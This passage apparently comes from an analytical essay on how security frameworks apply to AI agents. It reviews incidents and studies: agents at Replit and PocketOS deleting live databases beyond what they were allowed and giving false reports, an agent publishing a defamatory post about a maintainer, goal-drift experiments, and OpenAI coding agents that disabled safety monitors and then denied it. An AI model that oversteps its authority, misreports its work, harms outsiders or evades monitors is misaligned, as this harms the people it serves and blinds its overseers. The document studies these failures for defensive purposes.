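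They reply that engineers already use STPA for systems that contain people, who can also be deceptive or malicious. They point out that a chief executive controls an organization far more capable than any one person. They admit that the comparison is limited, because AI may differ in speed and in how widely it can deceive, and they leave open whether their framework applies to AI that is more capable than people. They say that if no control structure would work, the analysis can still be useful by showing designers that they shouldn't build the system. That holds only if the analysis is correct, and a deceptive agent could make a bad control structure look adequate.

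Doshi and colleagues' approach avoids part of the problem, because a separate program can block a deletion whatever the agent's aim is. But a check on tool calls is less useful against false statements. When the payroll agent emails its monthly summary to the manager, it uses a permitted tool to send permitted data to the right person, even if it never did half the matching it describes. To find that out, the manager would still have to look at the bank statement herself.

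## Unauthorized initiative: does permission amount to authorization?

The early December payment was a made-up example, but real agents have also done things that their permissions allowed and their principals had not approved. Several of the people involved have published first-hand accounts of what each agent was supposed to do, what it could do and what harm its actions caused.

### A database deleted during a freeze

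Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from a plain-language description.

During the work Lemkin declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", which meant the agent was supposed to change nothing without his approval. But the freeze was only an instruction. According to the account SaaStr published afterwards, Replit had no way to enforce it, and the agent used the same database for development and for the app's live data. The agent therefore had permission to delete live data the whole time.

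When the agent's queries returned empty results, it ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

The agent also made a series of false statements, which The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reconstructs from Lemkin's posts. On July 18 he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a unit test, which checks whether one small part of a program works. He later said it had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. After the deletion, the agent told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, was impossible, but the rollback worked.

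The agent may have made the false claim about the rollback simply because it lacked information. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", TechTarget reported. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide for customers already described rollbacks, including for databases. If Lemkin had given up on the data because of the claim, a temporary loss could have become permanent.

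He lost less than his first posts suggested. The data were real, but the app was only a demo, and he estimated the loss at about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

Lemkin said he had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to do something, but the accounts differ on what. SaaStr connects those warnings with the freeze, while The Register reports them alongside the fictional people. The freeze was explicit in either case. On July 20 Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce a freeze in an app like Replit, and reported that the agent broke it again seconds later.

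### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and customers. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* what happened when an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine job. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the incident to April 24, 2026.

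The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To do that, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realizing that it also allowed someone to delete live data. The agent sent Railway a single command that, in nine seconds, deleted the live database and the backups that Railway stored in the same volume.

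The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote the post before Railway recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane's follow-up from that Sunday, which said that Railway's chief executive had stepped in and had the data back within 30 minutes. PocketOS and its customers therefore suffered a weekend of disruption rather than permanently losing three months of reservations.

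In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but explains that the request was authenticated and that Railway's system handled it like a command from any person or script. The system checked whether the token allowed the deletion but had no way to check whether PocketOS wanted it.

Cursor and Anthropic had not made similar statements by the time Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported the recovery. The only explanation of the agent's choice comes from the agent itself. When Crane questioned it afterwards, it said that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given.

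Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation from a session's record whether or not that explanation is true. The agent also overstated its violation of one rule, which prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. Deleting a volume at Railway isn't a command in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so the agent went against the rule's purpose but not its wording.

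### An attack that deleted nothing

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make Matplotlib slightly faster, and he rejected it. Matplotlib requires that a human understand any new code. Shambaugh adds in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had set this task aside for beginners to practice on.

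The agent responded by publishing a blog post about Shambaugh. He recounts on his own blog, The Shamblog, that the agent had gone through his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information. In its post, the agent accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened and presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026) recorded that it then posted a link in the Matplotlib discussion, telling him to "Judge the code, not the coder". It later published an apology.

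Nobody lost any data, and Matplotlib kept working, but Shambaugh's reputation suffered. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its post.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and The Shamblog published part of their statement. They had set the agent up as a "social experiment" on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog frequently about the work. When it told the operator about a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

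The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right. A section headed "The Only Real Rule" contained instructions not to be an asshole and not to leak private material, followed by "Everything else is fair game." The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

The agent may not have acted alone. Willison thought the post looked like something such an agent might produce, but noted that an operator could easily have prompted the agent to write it. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote it without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. If the operator directed the post, it was not unauthorized initiative, though it did Shambaugh the same damage.

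### Telling initiative from an ordinary fault

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted about 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) brought the report to wider attention. The incident sounds similar to the PocketOS case but differs in its details.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer wanted the agent to copy some files, repair the copies and test them without touching the originals. Ten of eleven jobs went well. In the last, the agent had to rebuild a test copy that contained 614 junctions, which look like folders in Windows but point to files stored elsewhere, in this case the live files.

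According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had written a cleanup script that didn't recognize the junctions. The script followed them and deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. It also damaged the project's Git history, which still listed thousands of file names but had lost the files' contents. The agent immediately told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

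In this case, the agent never chose to do anything the developer had ruled out. It set out to empty a test copy, as the job required, but a bug that a human programmer could also have written made its script affect the live files too. The case still seems to meet the definition of unauthorized initiative, since the agent had permission to delete the live files and the developer had told it not to touch them.

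One way to separate the cases is to ask whether the principal would have approved the action if the agent had been right about the facts. If so, the harm came from a mistake. If not, the agent would have exceeded its authority even if it had been right.

Two other incidents from summer 2026 look like mistakes by this test. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to a live database and let it run commands and fix problems. The agent gave the live database's address to a tool that expected a disposable database, and the tool wiped all 22 tables. The agent promptly reported what it had done and took the blame.

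OpenAI also investigated what it called a "handful" of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. In a statement that Willison quoted, Thibault Sottiaux said the model had tried to redefine the location of a user's home directory to use a temporary one, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

| Case | What the agent seems to have assumed | Would the principal have approved if that were true? |
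|---|---|---|
| 48,000 files | The test copy contained only ordinary folders. | Yes, the developer had asked for the copy to be rebuilt. |
| Claude Opus 5 | The database was disposable. | Probably, because the developer had let it run commands and make repairs. |
| GPT-5.6 | The directory was temporary. | Probably, as part of cleaning up. |
| PocketOS | The volume belonged only to staging. | No, nobody had asked it to delete a volume or use that token. |
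| Replit | The database was empty. | No, the freeze ruled out any change. |
| Matplotlib | Shambaugh had rejected the code out of prejudice. | Unclear, because the operator had left the replies to the agent. |

The test depends on knowing what an agent assumed, which the evidence often shows only indirectly. It also gives no clear answer when the principal's wishes are vague. Lemkin had prohibited changes, and Crane had never contemplated the deletion, but Rathbun's operator had delegated a whole category of decisions without saying where it ended.

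### What each view makes of the cases

The triad covers the deletions. Lemkin, PocketOS's customers and the developer in the junction case could not use their data, which is a loss of availability. The 4,000 fictional people compromised integrity. But the triad classifies incidents by outcome, so PocketOS's deletion and the junction bug fall into the same category, even though PocketOS's agent should have stopped to ask and the agent in the junction case needed a better script.

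A broken freeze is harder to classify under the triad when nothing gets deleted. Suppose Replit's agent had spent the freeze making some code faster. The code would still be accurate and complete, so it would not have lost integrity under ISO's definition. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 category of unauthorized modification would cover the change, because they judged changes by the wishes of the person in charge. A defender of the triad could deal with this case by returning to their idea of integrity.

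Neither definition explains much of the harm from the attack on Shambaugh. The agent revealed no secrets, blocked nobody's access and changed none of Matplotlib's files. Its post contained false details, so a defender could call the post inaccurate information. But correcting the errors would not have solved the problem, because a post that used only true details to humiliate him would also have been harmful.

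On the insider view, PocketOS's agent was like a temporary worker who uses a master key found in someone else's desk. Under Lundgren and Möller's Appropriate Access definition, the company's data became insecure when someone left that token within the agent's reach, long before the deletion. Those who take the insider view also recommend continuous monitoring, but the deletion took nine seconds, which is too short for a person to read an alert, so monitoring would have helped only if it could keep the command from running.

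Rathbun doesn't fit the insider view well. An insider harms the organization that provided the access, or its employees or customers, but Shambaugh had no connection with the operator. To Matplotlib, the agent was an outsider with a public account. The isolated machine protected the operator from the agent, as an insider-threat program would, but it didn't protect anyone else.

Of the proposed new properties, action and authorization integrity comes closest to describing what went wrong at Replit and PocketOS, because it requires an agent to act within the authority its principal delegated. It might also pass Parker's test in the Matplotlib case, if people accept reputational damage as a security loss.

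But the Matplotlib case also exposes a weakness in that property. The operator's "you respond, dont ask me" might count as delegating the authority to write the post, while the rule against being an asshole might count as withholding it. If the operator had read and approved the draft, the agent would have acted fully within its authority, and Shambaugh would have been no better off. A property based on authorization protects the principal's wishes, so it can't protect an outsider from a careless or malicious principal.

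Accountability would have helped Shambaugh more. For days he couldn't find out who ran the agent, and the operator left it running for six days after the attack. If he had known who to contact, he could at least have demanded that they take the post down, which would have shortened the harm but not prevented it.

The safety view can include damage to an outsider's reputation from the start, if someone lists it as a loss. Doshi and colleagues' method, which starts with everyone affected, would probably have included the maintainers who receive the agent's code, but a hobbyist listing only their own losses probably would not have. The control structure was also a problem, because the operator followed the agent's work mainly by reading its blog and so could learn of a bad post only once it was public.

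For the deletions, the safety view supports a delay like the 90 days in the payroll example. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume, but the older route the agent used deleted it immediately. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since added the delay to that route.

### How often agents overstep

These stories don't show how common the behavior is. The AI Incident Database has entries for Replit, PocketOS and the attack on Shambaugh, but it relies on submitted reports, and people are more likely to report a deleted database than a less noticeable action that went beyond the task. It also doesn't count the tasks that agents completed without trouble, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. Some of the evidence is also easily lost. The developer's Reddit post about the 48,000 files is no longer on the site.

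Tests also record the runs in which nothing goes wrong, but only in artificial situations. In the laboratory simulation by Lynch and colleagues, all 12 models sometimes overrode a project leader and told the team about it. An agent can therefore exceed its authority openly, and a company that looks only for concealment will miss these cases.

### Would tighter permissions have been enough?

Engineers often respond to these incidents by saying that the agent had too much access. Antipov makes this argument about the Claude Opus 5 case and recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default and human confirmation before any command that deletes data.

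This is right for most of the deletions. The developer with the junctions could have made the live files read-only, because the agent only needed to copy them. At Replit, a separate development database would have kept the agent away from live data, and the company has since introduced one. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can now look at live data only through a read-only copy. Replit also announced a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything, although SaaStr doubted this would enforce a freeze.

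The PocketOS case is less straightforward, partly because Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's access could be limited. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens that work only in one workspace, or only in one project and environment, so Crane appears to have been wrong about environments. Abdelwahab also admits that Railway's setup process did not make the choice of token obvious.

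He may still have been right that tokens could not be limited to particular operations. The narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list restrict where a token works but not what it can do there, and Railway reserves its more detailed permissions for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. PocketOS needed its token to manage web domains, presumably including those of the live system, so a token limited to the live environment might still have let the agent delete the live database.

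Permissions work best when the approved action and the unapproved one need different access. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026), both needed the same access. Gaubert asked Claude Code to remove one outdated worktree, a separate working copy of a project. The agent suggested a wider cleanup, and Gaubert approved it without much thought. Thirty seconds later, it had deleted all 29 active worktrees, including work that existed nowhere else.

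An agent with permission to remove one worktree can usually remove 29. A rule against the force option could still have helped, because the agent used that option and Git otherwise refuses to remove a worktree with unsaved changes. Antipov recommends human confirmation, but Gaubert had already given it. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message or typing the name of the volume. Those would have stopped the agent at PocketOS, but they don't guarantee that the person confirming understands the question.

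When actions are reversible, less depends on that moment of approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tests YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. YoloFS also takes snapshots so the agent can notice and undo its own mistakes, and it controls file access while interrupting the user as little as possible.

Agents using YoloFS corrected themselves in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still review the effects of all 11 before they became final. On 112 routine tasks, they succeeded as often as agents without YoloFS and needed fewer interactions with the user. Eleven tasks is a small sample, but the results suggest that a system can protect users better without interrupting them more.

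YoloFS would suit the junction bug and Gaubert's worktrees, where the damage was to local files. It would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent deleted that by sending a command to another company over the internet. Some actions can't be undone at all. The operator could have deleted the post about Shambaugh, but people had already read it.

That post is the clearest case that tighter permissions would not have prevented. Abdelwahab says the fixed set of tools in Railway's newer connection for agents makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". But Rathbun did its damage with ordinary tools, a blog and a GitHub account, and used both for their normal purpose of publishing text. Without permission to publish, it could not have attacked Shambaugh, but it also could not have done its job, which was to submit code and blog about its work.

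The operator could have added a program to check each post before publication, but an access-control list cannot distinguish a post meant to thank a maintainer from one meant to disagree with them or ruin them, because the difference lies in the post's meaning. A person could have told the difference in a minute by reading the draft. The agent did bring comments to its operator, who usually told it not to ask.

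## Goal drift: can integrity be lost without tampering?

PocketOS's agent went wrong in nine seconds. Goal drift can take months, and every step along the way may look reasonable. People also use the word "drift" for two other failures. Suppose the payroll company gives its agent the goal of answering questions about pay within two days:

- **Goal replacement.** A clerk edits the agent's instruction file so that it answers his friends first.
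- **Specification gaming.** The company judges the agent by how many questions it closes within two days. The agent closes the difficult ones unanswered after 47 hours, and the staff have to ask again.
- **Goal drift.** The company has said clearly that a question stays open until the employee has a correct answer. The agent complies for weeks, then starts closing a few difficult questions with a standard reply. By spring it does this with most of them.

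Only the clerk tampered with anything. In the other two cases, the instruction file still contains exactly what the company wrote. The company can restore an edited file or rewrite a bad target, but neither fix applies to the drifting agent, because its instruction is already right.

### An investor under pressure

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) developed the test that several later studies build on. Their agent manages investments for a fictional hedge fund, with the goal of either maximizing profit or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each simulated quarter, the agent receives a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, looks up the companies' emissions, and buys and sells stocks. High-emission stocks grow much faster, so the agent can't serve both goals.

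In some runs the agent came under pressure to abandon its goal, though no message told it to change that goal. An agent told to cut emissions, for example, read news of rivals that prospered after dropping their environmental rules, and emails from investors such as a pension fund that was struggling to pay its retirees. Coworkers distracted it with unrelated technical questions. Once it began buying the wrong stocks, it also saw articles praising the new strategy.

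Other runs tested **goal switching**, with or without pressure. The agent had to maximize profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to minimizing emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The test was whether it would keep pursuing profit after profit had served its purpose.

They compared each test run with a baseline run, in which the agent had the same goal but no pressure and no earlier phase. Let A be the share of the total available budget that the agent spends on stocks that suit its assigned goal, and H the share of its final portfolio in stocks left over from the profit phase. The two scores are:

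- drift through action = A(baseline) − A(test)
- drift through inaction = H(test) − H(baseline)

A negative result counts as zero, so both scores run from 0 to 1. If the agent spends 80% of its budget on suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift through action is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The inaction score applies only after a goal switch, when the agent has old stocks to sell.

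Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs in each setting. When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents under pressure had action scores between 0.51 and 0.93 if told to maximize profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if told to minimize emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal". Some of the original drift may have come from an incomplete instruction, since an agent told simply to maximize profit might assume its employer also cares about the climate.

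Goal switching was harder, even with the emphatic prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit, without any pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had an action score above zero in 240 runs and showed only slight drift through inaction in the hardest ones. Inaction scores were generally higher than action scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought the right stocks after the switch but kept more of the old ones the longer the profit phase had lasted. Similarly, a payroll agent could resume paying correct wages without repaying the old shortfalls.

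The amount of text that comes after the instruction does not by itself explain the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single token (a word or part of a word) repeated to the same total length, drift was mostly much lower. They then replaced the agent's own past replies with random text, and the more random text the record contained, the worse the agent did afterwards. This suggests that agents imitate the pattern of their own earlier behavior. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

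They also caution that real agents seldom face such a stark choice or such persistent pressure. They advise against using the test to compare future models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the pressure test on newer models with an emphatic prompt. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

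They then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually recognized the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. The researchers also ran a goal-switching test, in which the agent had to minimize emissions first and then maximize profit. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini in a run that had begun with 32 quarters of minimizing emissions, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the profit goal. Most of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old low-emission stocks.

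When the payroll company upgrades its agent, the new model may read a year of records in which small underpayments went uncorrected, and leave new ones uncorrected too. The risk depends on the task, though. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to rank patients, most models recovered from an inherited record.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 12 programming requests in a row. A configuration file gave the agent a rule, and comments in the code argued against it. In one test, the rule told the agent to save time by not rechecking a user's login before sensitive operations. When the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in every run by the ninth request. When the rule favored security and the comments favored speed, the model drifted little.

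Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted mainly toward security and privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, because it stopped anonymizing personal data when comments argued that the full data were more useful.

### Rules that vanish from a summary

An agent can also lose an instruction altogether. When its history grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what happens when that part contains a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Seven models never broke the rules while the rules were in context, but broke them in 30% of runs after one compaction.

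In a check on five of the models, the models broke the rule in 38% of cases where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary had kept it. This required no attacker, because the summarizing model kept what mattered for the current task and left out the old rule as irrelevant. The violation rate rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

Violations rose most for rules specific to one organization, such as a $100 spending limit. They increased by 50 percentage points, compared with six for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing someone's Social Security number. Chen deliberately made the summaries short, which increased the loss of rules. Adherence to rules in a protected system message did not decline, and reinserting the rules after every compaction brought violations back to zero.

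### Whether integrity is lost

Under a narrow definition of integrity, an agent's goal can drift without any loss of integrity. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with hidden backdoors in AI, defines integrity as keeping models, training data and infrastructure "untampered". The payroll agent's model and instruction file both meet this definition. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) formally defines an agent as having integrity if an attacker can cause nothing through it that they couldn't also cause through a reference system. Misbehavior that follows from trusted inputs, such as a bug in the plan, is out of scope, so misbehavior that follows from a badly stated goal would be too.

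However, ISO defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, and doesn't mention tampering. A summary that omits the ban on outside emails is incomplete. Chen's agents therefore lost integrity in the ordinary sense that the triad already covers, even though nobody attacked them and the original policy may still be intact in a company folder.

The trading agents are harder to classify, because their instructions remained in the record throughout. A defender of the triad could say that an agent's working goal is also information, and that it has become inaccurate if it no longer matches what the principal asked for. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines integrity broadly enough to cover this, since it includes preventing "incorrect" and "unreliable" responses. The 4C framework from Abuadbba and colleagues also applies the term to an agent's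 beliefs, goals and reasoning.

There is some evidence that a working goal can become inaccurate in this way. When Arike and colleagues asked agents to state their goal at the end of a run, the models that drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong one. But several of Menon and colleagues' agents recognized the right goal and still failed to pursue it. In those cases, nobody can point to any incorrect information. This counts as a loss of integrity only under the broadest reading, in which integrity means that the agent does what it should.

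Drift can even improve confidentiality. In another of Saebo and colleagues' tests, the rule required the agent to write passwords into the source code, where anyone with access to the code could read them. Under pressure from the comments, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 increasingly left the passwords out. This would count as an improvement under the triad, although the agents were disregarding their instructions.

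Parker's properties help with some of these cases. A rule that sits in a company folder but is no longer in the agent's summary has lost **utility**, like Parker's encrypted file without a key. Loss of utility describes the trading agents less well, because they had no trouble reading their instructions.

His definition of integrity as "adherence to a code of conduct" fits the coding agents, whoever or whatever caused the breach, because a configuration file is a written code and they broke it. But the definition doesn't cover specification gaming, because the agent that closes questions after 47 hours breaks no written rule. Goal integrity, as *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* defines it, requires an adversary, so it would cover only the clerk's edit.

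Inherited drift also complicates the insider view, because even replacing the agent with one that runs on a different model may not help if the replacement reads the same history. The safety view works better for the missing rule. In STPA's terms, the agent's process model no longer includes a limit on its actions. Reinserting the rule repairs that model, whether the summary omitted the rule by accident or an attacker caused the omission.

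### Drift from what?

A drift score needs a reference, and the choice of reference changes the result. Arike and colleagues compare an agent with its own behavior in the baseline run, while Menon and colleagues compare it with perfect obedience to the instruction. Their formula, where S is the money in suitable stocks and U the money in unsuitable ones, is:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − U) / total budget

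Suppose an agent invests all its funds, with 60% in suitable stocks and 40% in unsuitable ones, against a baseline of 80% and 20%. Arike and colleagues' action score would be 0.2. Menon and colleagues' would be 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4, because it also counts the 20% that was unsuitable in the baseline. If the payroll company used the agent's first month as its baseline, it would miss any error present from the start. Neither score detects specification gaming, because both take the stated goal as given.

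Arjmandi (2026) points out in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* that drift from a plan is undefined if there is no plan. In experiments with a game-playing agent, a separate program therefore works out the plan the full system would have followed and compares the agent's moves with it, without showing the agent that plan. With its own stored plan, the agent never abandoned this reference plan. When Arjmandi removed the stored plan, the agent abandoned the reference plan at essentially every step, though only two runs produced a usable score. No agent completed a level in 52 runs, so an agent can follow a plan and still fail at its task.

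Arjmandi also distinguishes losing an intention from applying it to the wrong object. A payroll agent might lose its plan to correct underpayments, or it might keep the plan but correct the wrong driver's wages. Storing the plan outside the model helps with the first problem, but the second requires a reliable link between the task and the right driver's record.

A drift score measures how closely an agent follows its assigned goal, even if many people would reject that goal. In the emergency room simulation, the goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, so an agent that treated the sickest patients first counted as drifting.

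**When the principal's wishes change**, an agent can fail by continuing to pursue the old goal. Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions after 15 quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, even though the stored instruction was accurate and up to date.

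*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, in conversations where a user revises or withdraws requests. The models completely solved 58–64% of tasks when they received the final request all at once, but only 18–26% after the conversations with the most changes. Equally long conversations without changes had little effect on scores, so length was not the main cause of the drop.

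Zhang and colleagues also built a tracker that removes outdated wishes before the model answers, which raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Giving the model a perfect list of the user's current wishes raised it to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 for a request made all at once. An accurate list therefore helps, but an agent that can still see the old conversation may not follow the list. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) finds that clarifying a fixed request and keeping up with a changing one are separate abilities, so a payroll agent that asks good questions in January may still miss a change of policy in June.

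If the principal never fully stated what it wanted, there may be no clear goal to measure drift against. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini recovered fully from inherited drift only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already owned. With the vaguer prompt, it scored as drifting, but it may have understood the task differently.

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) proposes ranking the sources of the reference, with the organization's policies first, then the agent's role, then its developer's design. A lower source can fill gaps left by a higher one but can't permit what the higher one forbids. If company policy requires correct wages, the payroll manager's wish for fewer correction runs can't justify underpaying a driver.

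The ranking is less helpful when the higher sources don't cover a question. If neither company policy nor the agent's role covers errors under five dollars, and the developer has set the agent to ignore them, the developer's setting becomes the reference. By this definition, the agent would then be preserving the company's intent on a question nobody at the company had considered.

### The reliability objection

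A skeptic could argue that drift is a problem of poor reliability, not of integrity or security. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability and security as separate dimensions of trustworthiness, though it stresses that they are not independent. Newer models' resistance to direct pressure also fits the idea that drift is a defect engineers will gradually fix.

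An experiment with a trivial rule supports the skeptic. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote with a fixed comment. The odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function in a session. The rule involved no values, and the missing comments are hard to see as anything but lapses. The decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no clear overall trend. McMillan noticed the decline only while analyzing the data, so it needs replication.

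Saebo and colleagues similarly found that some agents broke the rule about passwords more often over time, even without pressure. A second model used to check for deliberate violations flagged none in those runs, so the agents may have broken the rule unintentionally.

A reliability fault can also be a security failure, however. For example, a summary that omits the ban on outside emails removes a security control.

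Random lapses also can't explain why Saebo and colleagues' agents drifted much more readily toward security than away from it. That tendency makes drift predictable, so someone who can add comments to the code could exploit it by inventing a security concern. Chen showed that an attacker can exploit compaction too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not follow a simple hidden instruction to leave the rules out of its summaries, but when the instruction presented the omission as a way to save space, violations reached 65%.

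The skeptic is still right that some drift is only a quality problem. If the payroll agent starts sending standard replies to difficult questions, that may not interest any attacker, and the company could leave it to whoever manages service quality. But ordinary quality checks may miss the drift that matters for security. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in long sessions agents keep doing what they are required to do, such as writing log entries, but stop obeying prohibitions. A payroll agent could therefore record every payment on time and look reliable after it has stopped obeying the ban on sending salary data outside the company.

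## Deception of overseers: which property does a false report violate?

The payroll manager uses an agent because she can't match 400 payments against the bank statement herself every month. She learns what it has done mostly from its own reports. She would also expect to learn from them if it had drifted or exceeded its authority.

Two incidents at OpenAI show how an agent's reports can mislead without any attacker. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, describes two agents doing ordinary engineering work. A researcher had told one of them not to post anything in Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent stopped a safety monitor's alerts from reaching anyone, then told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. The other agent removed a safety monitor and reported that the work was done, without mentioning the monitor. When the user asked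 whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said it had not.

### Three forms of deception

The payroll agent can mislead its manager by falsely stating that it has matched all 400 payments, by not mentioning the nine that bounced, or by working carefully only when it thinks someone is testing it.

A direct question can expose an omission, because the agent then has to admit the fact or make a false statement, as one of OpenAI's agents did. Questions help less with selective behavior, because the agent may not know how it behaves in other circumstances, so even a sincere answer could be wrong.

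### When nobody can see the motive

In everyday use, deception requires intent, so a clerk who reports the wrong total after misreading a column hasn't deceived anyone. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden misbehavior, includes intent in its definition of scheming. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) applies the term to models that "knowingly deceive humans to pursue their own goals" while concealing their abilities and intentions. The payroll manager can't apply that definition to an agent's report, because she can't see what the agent knew or wanted.

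A definition based only on effects is easier to apply but too broad, since an honest miscount also gives her a false picture. She can narrow it by first checking whether the agent had the right information. If the bank's notice about the bounced payments arrived after the report, the agent didn't know about them. Replit's agent may also have lacked the right information when it wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. If the notice was already in the payroll agent's context, ignorance is a less likely explanation, although a model can overlook something in a long context.

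The direction of the errors matters too. An agent that miscounts at random will sometimes report less work than it did. If forty mistaken reports all overstate the work, the errors have a systematic cause, perhaps training that rewarded the agent for reporting success. If the mistakes appear only in records that nobody checks, the manager has good reason to distrust the agent, though she has no proof of intent.

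This evidence tells her how far to rely on the next report, and that is usually the decision she has to make.

### Accurate, complete and still misleading

| Form | ISO's integrity | Parker's properties | What stays intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Lost, because the report is inaccurate | Authenticity, as "conformity to fact and reality" | The report comes from the agent, and nobody has altered it. |
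| Omission | Lost if the report should have covered all 400 payments | Integrity, as completeness, on the same condition | Every line is true. |
| Selective behavior | Not necessarily lost | Perhaps utility | The test record can be accurate and complete. |

**False statements** are the easiest to place, because both ISO's integrity and Parker's authenticity cover them. Authenticity combines genuineness with truth, and the false report is genuine, because it came from the agent, but untrue. Parker recommends safeguards for each. Passwords and digital signatures confirm where information came from, while checking account balances, transactions and deliveries tests whether it is right. Only a check of the second kind would catch the payroll agent, because a signature would confirm only that the agent sent the report.

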